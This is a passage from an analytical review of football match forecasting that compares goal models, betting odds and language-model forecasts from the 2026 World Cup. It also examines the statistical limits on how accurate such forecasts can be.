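Pitcan's two studies of Serie A are a small example of the same stability, with accuracies of 53.0 percent in 2018 and 53.4 percent in 2026. The 2026 study added nine seasons to the original ten, replaced the machine-learning classifiers with a goal model fitted by maximum likelihood, and kept later results out of its validation. Pitcan takes the similar accuracies as evidence that three-way accuracy is near a ceiling.

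This comparison is weak evidence on its own. The tables in the 2018 study cover only 218 test matches, so the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a true decline of almost seven points to a true improvement of seven.

The data and the method also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Better modelling might have raised accuracy while cleaner validation lowered it. The earlier classifiers' inputs included bookmakers' odds, while the later model used only goals. The test matches also differed: always picking the home side would have been right for 42.2 percent of them in the 2018 test and 40.6 percent in the later one. Accuracy exceeded those baselines by 10.8 points in the 2018 test and 12.8 points in the later one, but chance could easily explain that difference too. Hubáček's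 comparison is much better evidence that models level off, because all the models forecast the same 91,155 matches.

### A better architecture or better information

A better architecture might still improve predictions from player data, where networks have had few matches to learn from. It is much less likely to help models that use only past scores. Boosted trees can represent very complicated patterns, and Hubáček trained them on many thousands of matches, but they beat the best of the simpler models by only 0.15 percentage points. Hubáček concluded from the nine-model comparison that a dramatic improvement from any rating or statistical method now seems unlikely.

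The other explanation is that the models converge because they use the same information. Fischer and Heuer conclude that data quality matters more than the choice of model. Extra inputs hardly helped in their own experiment either, but those inputs all summarized the same goals. They base their case for better data instead on Heuer's earlier work on scoring chances.

International club matches give a clearer test, because information about league strength makes a large difference there. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's Elo model starts every club at the same rating, while their Glicko model starts each club at the estimated level of its league. Removing those starting levels, without changing the architecture, raised the Glicko model's log loss by 0.044 in international matches but by only 0.0005 in domestic ones, where both clubs come from the same league. The international increase was about as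 large as Glicko's entire lead over Elo in those matches.

New information does not always raise accuracy when used alone. Pitcan's shots-on-target model was no more accurate than the goal model, but the best mixture of the two gave the shots model a weight of 35 percent, so shots on target contained information that goals did not.

To show that an architecture is better, researchers would have to give it the same inputs as a well-tuned goal model and rating system, and test all of them on the same matches. If one model is right and the other wrong in a fifth of the matches, a real difference in accuracy of one percentage point would take about 8,000 matches to reach two standard errors. That is about 21 seasons of a twenty-club league, or about twenty times the size of the graph transformer's test set.

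## Comparing a model with the betting market

Closing odds, a bookmaker's last prices before kick-off, are the strongest public forecast of a football match. Forecasts taken from betting odds ranked first of 28 in the 2023 Soccer Prediction Challenge. Schröder and colleagues tested seven language models at the 2026 World Cup, and none was reliably better than the closing odds. Hubáček compared boosted trees with one bookmaker's odds on more than 22,000 matches from nine European leagues, and the odds clearly performed better.

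Bookmakers have detailed match statistics, squad changes and video as well as past scores. Bettors add their own information through their bets. If the odds on a home win are too generous, informed bettors back the home side until the bookmaker lowers the odds. Closing odds therefore reflect news missing from the opening odds, such as the line-ups. Research that Hubáček reviews found closing odds more accurate than opening odds. Pitcan prefers the closing odds of Pinnacle, a bookmaker whose low margins and acceptance of large bets give informed bettors a reason to use it.

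### Turning odds into probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet of 1 pays back, including the stake. Odds of 2.00 are fair for an outcome with a 50 percent chance, so one divided by the odds is a first estimate of the probability. The three estimates for a match (home win, draw and away win) add up to more than 100 percent, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin.

Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.15 for a home win, 3.70 for a draw and 3.10 for an away win. The inverses of these odds are 46.5, 27.0 and 32.3 percent, which add up to 105.8 percent. Someone who bet those amounts in pence on the three outcomes would pay 105.8 pence and get back 100 whatever happened. The 5.8 pence difference is the bookmaker's margin. The simplest way to remove it is proportional scaling, which divides each inverse by the total. This gives probabilities of 44.0, 25.5 and 30.5 percent, almost the same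 as those in the match worked through at the start.

Proportional scaling assumes that bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome, but they tend to lose more on outsiders, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) reviews several explanations. Gamblers may like long odds and bet too much on outsiders, or bookmakers may shorten those odds to protect themselves against people with inside information. Its own explanation is that the bias makes bets fair when nobody knows the probabilities exactly.

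The economist Hyun Song Shin built a correction on the idea of inside information. In Shin's model, a share z of the betting comes from people who already know the result. They cost the bookmaker most when they back an outsider at long odds, so the bookmaker cuts those odds the most. If π_i is the inverse of the odds on outcome i and Π is the sum of the three inverses, the probability is

p_i = [ √( z² + 4(1 − z) · π_i² / Π ) − z ] / ( 2(1 − z) )

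A program raises z from zero until the three probabilities add up to 100 percent. The table applies both methods to the match above and to a more one-sided one:

| Outcome | Odds | Inverse | Proportional | Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match: home win | 2.15 | 46.5% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Draw | 3.70 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| Away win | 3.10 | 32.3% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| One-sided match: home win | 1.30 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
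| Draw | 5.25 | 19.0% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Away win | 10.00 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.4% |

In both matches z is about 0.03, compared with a median of 0.017 across the 17,479 sets of odds in Pitcan's data. The correction matters most for the outsider in the one-sided match. If its true chance is 8.4 percent, people who back it at 10.00 lose 16 percent of their stakes on average, while those who back the favourite lose about 3 percent. Shin's method also lowers the estimated chance of a draw in both matches. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) found the same tendency in ten seasons of Spanish league matches.

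### How much the conversion matters

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* tested these conversions and two others on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using the odds of five bookmakers. The power method raises all three inverses to the same power, chosen so that they add up to 100 percent. The study's own method treats each inverse as an estimate with a standard error and lowers all three by the same number of standard errors. The table shows the log loss (lower is better) and a measure of the favourite–longshot bias, β, explained below.

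| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Power | Equal standard errors | Bias (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.0037 | 1.0034 | 1.0033 | 1.0034 | 1.08 |
| Bet&Win | 1.0042 | 1.0036 | 1.0035 | 1.0035 | 1.12 |
| Interwetten | 1.0058 | 1.0048 | 1.0046 | 1.0045 | 1.15 |
| Pinnacle | 1.0045 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.06 |
| William Hill | 1.0043 | 1.0036 | 1.0035 | 1.0036 | 1.12 |

Proportional scaling was the worst of these methods at every bookmaker, but never by more than 0.0013 in log loss. In Serie A, the gap in log loss between closing odds and a goal model was 0.024, about eighteen times as large. The choice of method therefore hardly affects a comparison between a model and the market. It does not affect accuracy, because these methods all rank the three outcomes in the same order and so predict the same result.

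The last column comes from raising each inverse to a power β, fitted to past matches, and scaling the results to add up to 100 percent. A β of 1 means no bias. All five bookmakers have a β above 1, so the bias is present at each, but its size varies. In the one-sided match above, the outsider's chance would be 8.6 percent with Pinnacle's β and 7.4 percent with Interwetten's.

The study also casts doubt on Shin's explanation. If margins were a defence against insiders, bookmakers with smaller margins would face fewer insiders and, the study argues, should have less accurate odds. But it found no significant correlation between margin and log loss. Shin's formula can still be useful even if his explanation is wrong, because it corrects a real bias.

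The study does not report accuracy, but two models with known log loss and accuracy allow an estimate. Hubáček's boosted trees had a log loss of 1.0215 and an accuracy of 48.75 percent, and Pitcan's goal model had a log loss of 0.986 and an accuracy of 53.4 percent. The market's log loss of about 1.004 lies between them, which suggests an accuracy of around 51 percent. Even the market's accuracy is therefore probably well below 55 percent on a broad mix of leagues.

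### Seven seasons of Serie A

Pitcan's 2026 study compares the Dixon–Coles goal model, described in the previous section, with closing odds in one league. It covers 7,220 matches and uses the 2,660 from 2019–20 to 2025–26 as the test set. The study uses Shin's method to remove the margin from the odds.

| Forecast | Accuracy | RPS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 54.8% | 0.1905 | 0.9620 |
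| Dixon–Coles goal model | 53.4% | 0.1972 | 0.9858 |
| Shots-on-target model | 52.9% | 0.2001 | 0.9959 |
| Base rates | 40.6% | 0.2318 | 1.0846 |

The closing odds picked the correct result about 37 more times than the goal model, or roughly five more times a season. That difference leaves some doubt about which forecast was better, because it is only 1.6 to 2.3 standard errors if exactly one of the two was right in 10 to 20 percent of matches. The difference in ranked probability score (RPS) was 0.0067, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0046 to 0.0088. This is about six standard errors from zero, which leaves almost no doubt.

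The odds also had the lower RPS in all seven test seasons, by between 0.0044 and 0.0101, but scores varied by more than that from season to season. The goal model scored 0.1881 in 2020–21, better than the odds in 2025–26 (0.1970), because results in the earlier season were easier to forecast. A model can therefore seem to beat the market if the two are scored on different matches.

Using only dates, clubs and scores, the goal model achieved 84 percent of the market's improvement over the base rates, as measured by RPS. Part of the remaining gap comes from late team news, which the closing odds reflect.

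### Testing whether a model adds anything

A model can be worse than the odds and still contain information that they lack. To test for this, Pitcan mixed the two forecasts in a logarithmic opinion pool. For each outcome i, the pooled probability is

p_i ∝ (market probability of i)^(1 − w) × (model probability of i)^w

and the three results are then scaled to add up to 100 percent. The weight w runs from 0, which gives the market forecast unchanged, to 1, which gives the model's. Suppose the odds imply 44.4, 25.2 and 30.4 percent and a model gives 50, 26 and 24. With w at 0.5, the pool gives 47.2, 25.7 and 27.1 percent.

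If the model contained useful information missing from the odds, some mixture would forecast better than the odds alone, and the best w would be above zero. Pitcan looked for the w with the lowest log loss in the six seasons before the test and got 0.000. Log loss rose steadily as w increased, both in those seasons and in the test seasons, so fitting w to the test matches would also have given zero. The result is striking because averaging two different forecasts often helps, as it did when Shelopugin and Sirotkin combined their Glicko and Markov models.

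Pitcan repeated the test with the shots-on-target model to check whether the earlier result arose because goals are too rare to show how good a team is. This model converts expected shots into expected goals at 0.309 goals per shot for home sides and 0.317 for visitors. It had received a weight of 0.35 when pooled with the goal model, but it received none when pooled with the market. When all three were pooled, the market received all the weight.

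A weight of zero is limited evidence, because a test on a few thousand matches could miss a very small contribution, and this one covers only these two models in one league. Pitcan points out that neither model had data on injuries, suspensions or training, where any remaining advantage would most likely be found.

### Good calibration without enough sharpness

The goal model did worse than the market even though its probabilities were well calibrated. Pitcan checked this with a calibration slope, which measures how much the actual log-odds of a home win change for each unit change in the forecast log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). A slope of 1 means that differences between forecasts are the right size, and a slope above 1 means that they are too small. The slope was 0.995 for the goal model and 1.103 for the closing odds.

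According to the fitted lines, home sides that the goal model gave a 30 percent chance of winning won about 29 percent of the time, and those it gave 70 percent won about 69 percent. Home sides given the same chances by the closing odds won about 26 and 70 percent of the time, so the odds slightly overestimated weak home sides. The odds still scored better than the model because they separated likely winners from likely losers more sharply.

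Calibrated probabilities are useful for questions that match odds do not cover. Pitcan used the goal model to simulate the rest of the 2025–26 season 20,000 times from 1 March, when Fiorentina was 16th with twelve matches left. The club's chance of avoiding relegation was 98.7 percent if it won away to Lecce, a relegation rival, and 91.4 percent if it lost. For the home match against Inter, the eventual champions, the figures were 98.8 and 95.5 percent. The result at Lecce therefore affected Fiorentina's chance of staying up more than twice as much, and knowing this could help a coach decide when to rest a tired player.

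### Odds as an input to the model

Many researchers include betting odds among a model's inputs and then present its accuracy as close to the bookmakers'. This credits the model for information the bookmakers supplied. A program that always picked the outcome with the shortest odds would match the bookmakers' accuracy exactly, so a model that uses the odds and scores lower has lost information.

Pitcan made this mistake in a 2018 study. Pitcan gave the classifiers Bet365's odds, then compared the classifiers' best accuracy, 53.0 percent, favourably with 55.3 percent for betting markets. Pitcan also reported that the odds had little effect on the predictions and concluded that the odds were uninformative. Pitcan now treats the comparison as an error.

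Ren and Susnjak (2022), in *Predicting Football Match Outcomes with eXplainable Machine Learning and the Kelly Index*, also used average odds as inputs, along with Elo ratings, recent form and other measures. Their best model was right in 52.0 percent of 1,140 Premier League matches. They then used differences between bookmakers' odds to sort the matches into three groups and trained models on each group separately, with best accuracies of 70.0, 52.7 and 41.1 percent.

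The 70 percent figure is the most likely to be quoted, but it covers only 293 matches, chosen partly because they looked easier to predict from the odds. Weighted by the number of matches, the three figures average 51.5 percent, slightly below the 52.0 percent of a single model for all matches. Sorting the matches identified the easier ones but did not make forecasts more accurate overall.

Hubáček's work on NBA basketball tested whether adding bookmakers' odds to a model improved its predictions. A neural network that used team statistics predicted 67.5 percent of games correctly without the odds and 68.8 percent with them, compared with about 69 percent for the bookmakers. The correlation between the network's probabilities and the bookmakers' rose from 0.87 to 0.95, so adding the odds had mostly moved the network's predictions closer to the bookmakers'.

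A model can legitimately use odds as an input when the aim is the best possible forecast. Its contribution is then how much it improves on the odds alone for the same matches.

### Making a profit with a worse forecast

Some researchers report profits from betting with models that are less accurate than the odds. This is possible because accuracy depends on picking the most likely outcome, while profit depends on finding odds that are too generous. In the one-sided match above, backing the favourite at 1.30 would win 74 percent of the time and still lose money. Backing the outsider at 10.00 would make money if its true chance were 12 percent, even though the bet would lose 88 percent of the time.

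*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) explains why a bettor does not need better probabilities than the bookmaker to profit. The bookmaker has to offer odds on every outcome, but the bettor can choose which bets to take. Suppose an outcome has a true chance of 60 percent, the bookmaker puts it at 50 percent and offers odds of 2.00, and a bettor puts it at 90 percent. The bettor's estimate is much further from the truth, but it correctly implies that the chance is above 50 percent. Betting on the outcome therefore returns an average of 0.6 × 2.00 = 1.20 per unit staked, a profit of 20 percent.

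The result then depends on how much the bettor stakes. A bettor who believed the 90 percent figure and followed the Kelly criterion, a staking rule, would stake 80 percent of their money each time and soon be ruined. The same bettor would make a steady profit with small, equal stakes.

Pitcan's pooling test would also detect a forecast like this. Combining the bettor's 90 percent, at a weight of 0.18, with the bookmaker's 50 percent, at a weight of 0.82, gives 60 percent. If the Serie A models' forecasts had often been on the correct side of the closing odds in this way, the test should have given them a positive weight.

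Hubáček and Šír propose training a model to be accurate and to differ from the market. Hubáček tested the idea on 9,093 NBA games from 2006 to 2014. A network that used player statistics made a betting return of 0.38 percent after ordinary training. When training also rewarded it for differing from the odds, its return rose to 1.74 percent, although its accuracy fell from 67.6 to 67.2 percent.

These profits depended on a staking method that balances expected return against risk. With equal stakes, the networks lost money at every setting. The published standard errors cover only repeated training runs on the same games, so they don't account for luck in the match results. If returns varied from round to round as much as in Hubáček's simulations, the standard error over the 602 rounds of betting would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the 1.74 percent profit could be chance. The results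 are better evidence that profit and accuracy can move in opposite directions than that the profit is dependable.

Ren and Susnjak report the most striking profit in football, a 17 percent return from betting only on the easiest group of matches, and only when their best model was at least 70 percent confident. The paper's breakdown of confidence levels implies that only about 11 matches qualified in three seasons. Two fewer winning bets would have turned the profit into a loss. All the other confidence thresholds and groups of matches lost money, and betting on every match lost between 4.1 and 6.7 percent, depending on the bookmaker.

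It makes more sense for a bettor to choose a model for how well calibrated its probabilities are than for its accuracy. Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting*, cite work by Walsh and Joshi in which the model chosen for calibration earned average returns 69.86 percent higher than the one chosen for accuracy. But calibration alone is not enough, since the Serie A goal model was well calibrated and still added no information beyond the odds.

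### Where the odds may be easier to beat

A single bookmaker can be wrong even when the market as a whole is not. Hubáček describes a study by Franck and colleagues that compared bookmakers' odds with those on a betting exchange, where bettors trade with one another, for five European leagues over three seasons. The exchange odds predicted results more accurately. Without any model of football, a bettor could profit in some cases by backing outcomes on which the bookmakers' average odds were longer than the exchange's.

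Another study in Hubáček's review, by Angelini and De Angelis, covered 41 bookmakers and eleven leagues over eleven years. In some of these markets, betting on every outcome within a certain range of odds made a profit. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) shows that this can happen when the bookmaker's estimate is biased by more than the margin, which leaves one side of the bet profitable. Some ranges would also look profitable by chance when researchers try many of them.

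A football model could most plausibly beat the odds in thin markets, where few people bet and fewer informed bettors correct mistakes. Pitcan warns that the Serie A result may not apply to thin markets. Hubáček suggests that models based only on scores could be useful in lower leagues, where nobody collects detailed data. A pooling test on several seasons of such leagues would be better evidence than a record of profits, because it uses every match, not only those with a bet.

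### What the market's accuracy implies about the ceiling

The closing odds are the best forecast that anyone has publicly achieved over many matches, but a better one may be possible. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities of every match would, on average, be at least as accurate as the odds. The market's 54.8 percent is therefore an estimate of a lower bound on the highest accuracy achievable in Serie A. With a standard error of one percentage point, the market's long-run accuracy could be from about 53 to 57 percent.

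The odds do not seem to match the true probabilities exactly. They improve between opening and closing as news arrives, and the closing probabilities for home wins in Serie A were still not quite extreme enough. When Pitcan corrected for this by giving the goal model a small negative weight, which makes the probabilities more extreme, log loss in the test seasons fell by only 0.0006, well within what chance could produce. Any large improvement on the odds would probably require information that bettors do not yet have or use.

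## Adding team news, expert text and web search

Goal models and rating systems leave out information such as a striker's injury, a coach's plan to rest half the team or a collapse in morale. Tests so far suggest that adding public news improves the probabilities a little but hardly changes accuracy, largely because the betting odds already reflect it. Missing news therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason accuracy levels off, though many people assume it is.

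### Match previews, players and tweets

Beal and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of written expert opinion in *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football*. They gave their models match previews from the *Guardian* as well as the usual statistics for six seasons of the English Premier League. Their best accuracy was 63.2 percent, which they reported as a 6.9 percent improvement over traditional statistical methods.

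That is very high for a league. Closing odds were right in 54.8 percent of Pitcan's Serie A matches, and bettors can read the same newspapers before they bet. Luck may explain part of the gain. Six seasons contain 2,280 matches, and if a fifth of them served as the test set, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points. A comparison with closing odds on the same matches would show whether the newspaper text contained information that the odds did not already reflect.

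Evidence for player data is mixed. Player data improved the graph transformer described earlier, but it still did not outperform an ordinary goal model. The live Twitter study tested public mood only in forecasts made during matches, so it did not test whether tweets from before kick-off could improve a forecast of the result.

### How much one absence can matter

News can change a forecast's probabilities noticeably without changing the pick. In the match worked through at the start, suppose an injury to a forward lowers the home side's expected goals from 1.5 to 1.3. Its chance of winning falls from 44.1 to 38.9 percent, while the chance of a draw rises to 27.0 percent and that of an away win to 34.1 percent. A home win is still the most likely result, so a forecaster who knows about the injury makes the same pick as one who doesn't, and is right just as often. Knowing about the injury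 improves the expected Brier score by only 0.004.

Team news changes the predicted result only when the teams are close. If two equal sides expect 1.35 goals each and one loses a player worth 0.2 goals, the other side wins 41.3 percent of the time and the weakened side 31.8 percent. Someone who hasn't heard the news can only guess between them, and will be right 36.6 percent of the time on average. Knowing the news therefore raises accuracy on such a match by almost five percentage points. If one match in ten were like this and the news changed no other picks, accuracy over a season would rise by about half a point.

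### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Language models can read team news directly and combine it with other information about the teams. Four research groups tested them on the 2026 World Cup. The models made their forecasts before kick-off, so the results could not have been in their training data.

Schröder and colleagues gave seven models only basic facts about each match, such as the teams, stage, kick-off time and venue. Each model forecast all 104 matches under twelve conditions: with and without web search, at three times, and with two versions of the prompt. This produced 8,736 forecasts.

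The six models tested by Wang, Bian and colleagues had much more information. They could search the web, and they received a file on each team with its squad, recent results, key players and latest news. The researchers updated these files throughout the tournament, and by the end the files for all 48 teams totalled about 1.2 million characters.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) used the consumer versions of four chatbots in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. About 24 hours before each match, each chatbot searched the web, gave its probabilities and could place a virtual bet of up to $100. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) compared 13 systems in *WorldCupArena*, a separate project despite its name. Nine received a package of statistics, news and available odds, and the other four searched for their own information.

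| Test | Systems | Accuracy of the systems | Accuracy of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | 7 | 60–64% | 63.5% |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | 61.5–66.3% | 64.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | 65.4–68.3% | 68.3% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13 | 58.6–70.7% | 65.4% and 68.3% |

The systems did about as well as the market in every test. In the test with the team files, the six models averaged 63.9 percent, while always backing the bookmaker's favourite scored 64.4 percent. The models backed the favourite in 86 to 90 percent of matches.

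A version of Claude Opus 4.7 with web search scored highest, at 70.7 percent. Its score probably covers fewer matches than the market's 104, because no whole number of correct picks out of 104 gives 70.7 percent. On a similar number of matches, the most common pick in a group of football fans was right 69.7 percent of the time. Neither figure is clearly better than the market's, because the standard error for 104 matches is nearly five percentage points.

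### What web search added

Schröder and colleagues give the best estimate of how much current information helps, because the same models forecast the same matches with and without search. For forecasts made 24 hours before kick-off, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. The improvement of 0.023 has a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.040, so search probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

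Most of the models' skill came from their training. Without search, their forecasts scored 0.132 better than a forecast of one third for each outcome. Search improved the score by about another sixth of that amount. The closing odds scored 0.498, so search narrowed the gap between the models and the market by about 60 percent.

The models searched in 84.5 percent of the forecasts for which search was available, and one model searched less than half the time. The study therefore measured the effect of having access to search, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

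It is also unclear which information helped. With search available, the models' written explanations mentioned recent form more often by 68 percentage points, betting odds by 60, and injuries or line-ups by 53. Much of the improvement could have come from copying the odds. To separate the effect of team news from that of odds, researchers would need to let models search for team news while blocking pages that contain odds, which the benchmark did not do.

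Wang, Gui and colleagues found no benefit from search. Three models did slightly worse overall when they searched for themselves than when they received the prepared package, which already contained news and odds. The comparison tested whether a model could find better information than the researchers had supplied. It does not contradict the result of Schröder and colleagues, who compared search with almost no current information.

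### Forecasting closer to kick-off

Forecasts improved only slightly as kick-off approached, which suggests that late news does not matter a great deal. Schröder and colleagues collected forecasts at the start of each stage of the tournament, 24 hours before kick-off and 2 hours before kick-off. With search available, the Brier score improved by 0.005 from the first forecast to the second and by 0.002 from the second to the third. The earliest forecasts for the final group matches were made about two weeks ahead, yet they were almost as good as those made on the day.

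The 2-hour forecasts still came before the line-ups were confirmed, so the models had to use predicted ones. The closing odds could reflect the confirmed line-ups but were not visibly more accurate than the best model. Two hours before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.497, against 0.498 for the closing odds. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.006 in favour of the market to 0.008 in favour of Gemini, so a small benefit from confirmed line-ups is still possible.

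World Cup matches may also be a special case. Coaches name their squads before the tournament and usually field their best players. A league club may rest several players for a match that falls between two others, so its line-up could be harder to predict. The effect of the last two hours before kick-off should therefore be tested separately for league matches.

### Why the models agree with the market

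Ding and colleagues found that all four chatbots made the same pick in 92 percent of matches. Each chatbot's probabilities for the first-named team closely tracked those implied by the odds, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. In each of the eight matches where the chatbots disagreed, the odds were nearly even, and three chatbots picked one outcome while the fourth picked another. The disagreements therefore gave no sign that one chatbot had found useful information the others had missed.

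None of the four had a better Brier score than the market, although the closest was only 0.002 behind. Odds appeared in only 12 percent of Gemini's explanations, and its Brier score was the worst of the four, at 0.483 against 0.469 for the market. This is consistent with the odds containing information that is hard to find elsewhere, but it is one system at one tournament, and its explanations may not include everything that influenced its forecasts.

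The virtual bets also test whether the chatbots' forecasts contained information missing from the market's odds. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58 percent of its bets against the favourite, losing 24 percent of the money it staked on those bets. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money betting against the favourite. Grok made a profit on such bets but placed only five.

Combining models does not help much when they all rely on the same information. Averaging the seven models in Schröder and colleagues' test improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over a typical single model. In the test by Wang, Bian and colleagues, a majority vote of six models was right in 65.4 percent of matches, and the best single model got one more match right.

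### Two accuracies for the same bookmakers

The tests report different accuracy figures for the market. Wang, Bian and colleagues report 64.4 percent (67 matches), and Ding and colleagues report 68.3 percent (71 matches). Part of the difference comes from how they define a favourite. Wang, Bian and colleagues used the side favoured by a handicap line, which gives one team a head start in goals, and that side is not always the team with the shortest odds. In the group stage, the favourites chosen by Wang, Bian and colleagues won 46 of 72 matches, and those chosen by Ding and colleagues won 48.

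Extra time probably explains most of the remaining difference. Both groups say they used the score after 90 minutes, so a team that won in extra time should count as having drawn. Wang, Bian and colleagues count seven of the 32 knockout matches as level after 90 minutes, so a market that never favoured a draw could have been right in at most 25. Ding and colleagues also list three favourites that lost within 90 minutes: Brazil against Norway, the United States against Belgium, and France against Spain. That leaves at most 22 correct picks, but they credit the market with 23, so they must have counted at least one drawn match as a win.

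Their match data, published as *wc2026 agents*, point to the same problem. The data list each of the 16 matches in the round of 32 as ending in regulation time or on penalties, and mark none as going to extra time.

The totals are consistent if five favourites won in extra time and Ding and colleagues counted them as winners after 90 minutes. Removing those five picks leaves 66 correct, the number Schröder and colleagues report for the closing odds. Three of the five would be matches that Wang, Bian and colleagues count as draws: two quarter-finals and either the final or the third-place match. Schröder and colleagues count 29 draws in the tournament, two more than Wang, Bian and colleagues. The two extra draws may be Belgium's 3–2 win over Senegal and Argentina's 3–2 win over Cape Verde in the round of 32. The totals may agree partly by coincidence, because Ding and colleagues used different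 odds from Schröder and colleagues.

The Brier scores support this explanation. Counting a favourite's win as a draw raises the score for that match by

2 × (probability of the favourite winning − probability of a draw)

The odds gave Argentina an 84 percent chance of beating Cape Verde and a draw 11 percent. Changing the result from an Argentina win to a draw would add 1.45 to the match's Brier score, or 0.014 to the average over 104 matches. The market's average Brier score is 0.469 in Ding and colleagues' results and 0.498 in Schröder and colleagues'. Five corrections of ordinary size, with one as large as Argentina's, would be enough to produce the 0.029 difference.

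If this explanation is right, it changes some of Ding and colleagues' other findings. They report that knockout matches were easier to forecast than group matches, with the market right in 71.9 percent of knockout matches and 66.7 percent of group matches. If the five extra-time wins did not count as correct, the market's knockout accuracy would fall to 56.3 percent (18 of 32), making knockout matches harder to forecast than group matches. They also report a profit of $1,041 from betting $100 on every favourite. Correcting the Belgium and Argentina matches alone would reduce that profit by $330.

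The error would also have raised the chatbots' accuracies, because they nearly always picked the same teams as the market. Wang, Gui and colleagues report the same 71 correct out of 104 (68.3 percent) for the bookmaker BetVictor, possibly because of the same error. The most consistent estimate of the market's accuracy at the tournament is therefore 63.5 percent.

### Why a World Cup is easier to forecast than a league

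Even the lower estimate is almost nine points above the market's accuracy in Serie A. A World Cup has more one-sided matches because it brings together teams from every continent. The odds gave Germany a 92 percent chance of beating Curaçao and Spain an 89 percent chance of beating Cape Verde, although Spain drew.

The odds also show roughly how much the fixtures contributed. If the probabilities implied by the odds are right, the expected accuracy of always picking the favourite equals the favourite's average chance of winning. In Ding and colleagues' data, that chance averaged 60 percent over the first 18 group matches and 58 percent over the round of 32. If those 34 matches are typical of the tournament, the expected accuracy was about 59 percent, four or five points higher than in Serie A.

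The other four points are less than one standard error, so they could easily be luck. The matches were also easier to forecast than league matches, so an accuracy of 63.5 percent is not evidence that language models, or the market, have exceeded the limit seen in leagues.

The models' stated confidence helped identify which matches were easier to predict. When Schröder and colleagues grouped the forecasts by that confidence, accuracy rose from 49.8 percent in the least confident group to 73.1 percent in the most confident.

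Wang, Bian and colleagues report a similar pattern by round. Their models were right 86.5 percent of the time in the round of 32 but only 8.3 percent in the semi-finals, even though the team files were most detailed by then. They conclude that accuracy depends on how one-sided a match is, not on how much is known about the teams. The contrast exaggerates the effect, because the semi-final figure is one correct pick out of twelve, across only two matches. Still, when two teams are evenly matched, more information about them may simply confirm that.

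### What the tests leave open

League matches would provide a larger and more relevant test. Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their benchmark to the 2026–27 seasons of the top Spanish, English and German leagues, starting in August. Those 1,066 matches would reduce the standard error of an accuracy to about 1.5 percentage points. If the effect of search varies from match to match as much as it did at the World Cup, the margin of error for that effect would shrink from about 0.018 to 0.006. If the models again do about as well as the odds, their accuracy should fall to the low or mid fifties.

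Newer language models might make better use of the same information. Schröder and colleagues collected forecasts from Claude Fable 5 but left it out of their main comparison because it had completed fewer than half of the forecasts. Among the seven models they compared, no difference in Brier score was large enough to rule out chance. This suggests a better model would need to find facts the others miss or weigh the known facts differently from the market.

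None of the World Cup tests used clubs' or national teams' private information, such as fitness records, training data and planned tactics. Some of this information may reach the odds through well-informed bettors, but nobody outside the teams knows how much. A single club could not easily find out from its own data, because it plays about 38 league matches a season, which gives a measured accuracy a standard error of eight percentage points. A useful test would need private records from many clubs over several seasons.

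## Calculating how accurate a perfect forecaster could be

A forecaster who knew the true probabilities of every match would still get many results wrong. The best it could do is pick the most likely outcome each time. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) shows that this strategy reaches the highest accuracy any method can average, because any other pick is less likely to be right. The accuracy ceiling is therefore

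ceiling = average over all matches of max(p_home, p_draw, p_away)

where the three p's are the true probabilities. The ceiling is a long-run average, so luck can carry a forecaster above it for a while. With a ceiling of 52 percent, an accuracy of 54 percent over one 380-match season would not be unusual.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the ceiling has to come from a calculation. One approach uses entropy, which is the average log loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) applies a classical result called Fano's inequality. With entropy H in bits and M possible outcomes, it gives

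share of wrong picks ≥ (H − 1) / log₂ M

If the closing odds in Pitcan's Serie A data were the true probabilities, H would be 1.39 bits, and the formula would limit accuracy to at most 75 percent. This limit is correct but too loose to be useful, since the outcome the odds rated most likely occurred only 54.8 percent of the time. Entropy is more helpful for showing how little anyone knows before kick-off, because the log loss of the odds was only 11 percent lower than that of the base rates.

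A tighter estimate needs two numbers: how much teams differ in strength, and how much luck affects a single match.

### Why few goals mean a low ceiling

If two teams score independently at steady rates, the variance of the goal difference equals the expected total number of goals. In the match at the start, with expected goals of 1.5 and 1.2, the home side's average lead is 0.3 goals. The standard deviation is √2.7, or about 1.6 goals, so luck on the day is about five times as large as the home side's advantage.

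More goals would help the better team, because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of goals, while the standard deviation of that lead grows only with the square root of the number. Fischer and Heuer note that this source of uncertainty would disappear if matches lasted much longer and the teams played at the same level throughout. In a match four times as long, the home side's average lead would be 1.2 goals and the standard deviation 3.3 goals, less than three times the average lead.

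### Separating strength from chance

A league table mixes strength and luck, but the mixture changes as the season goes on. Luck averages out over many matches and differences in strength do not. The physicists Heuer and Rubner (2008), in *Fitness, chance, and myths*, used this to separate the two in the Bundesliga. They calculated each club's average goal difference over N matches in a row, using only even values of N to limit the effect of home advantage, and measured how much it varied between clubs:

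Var(average goal difference over N matches) = Var(S) + V/N

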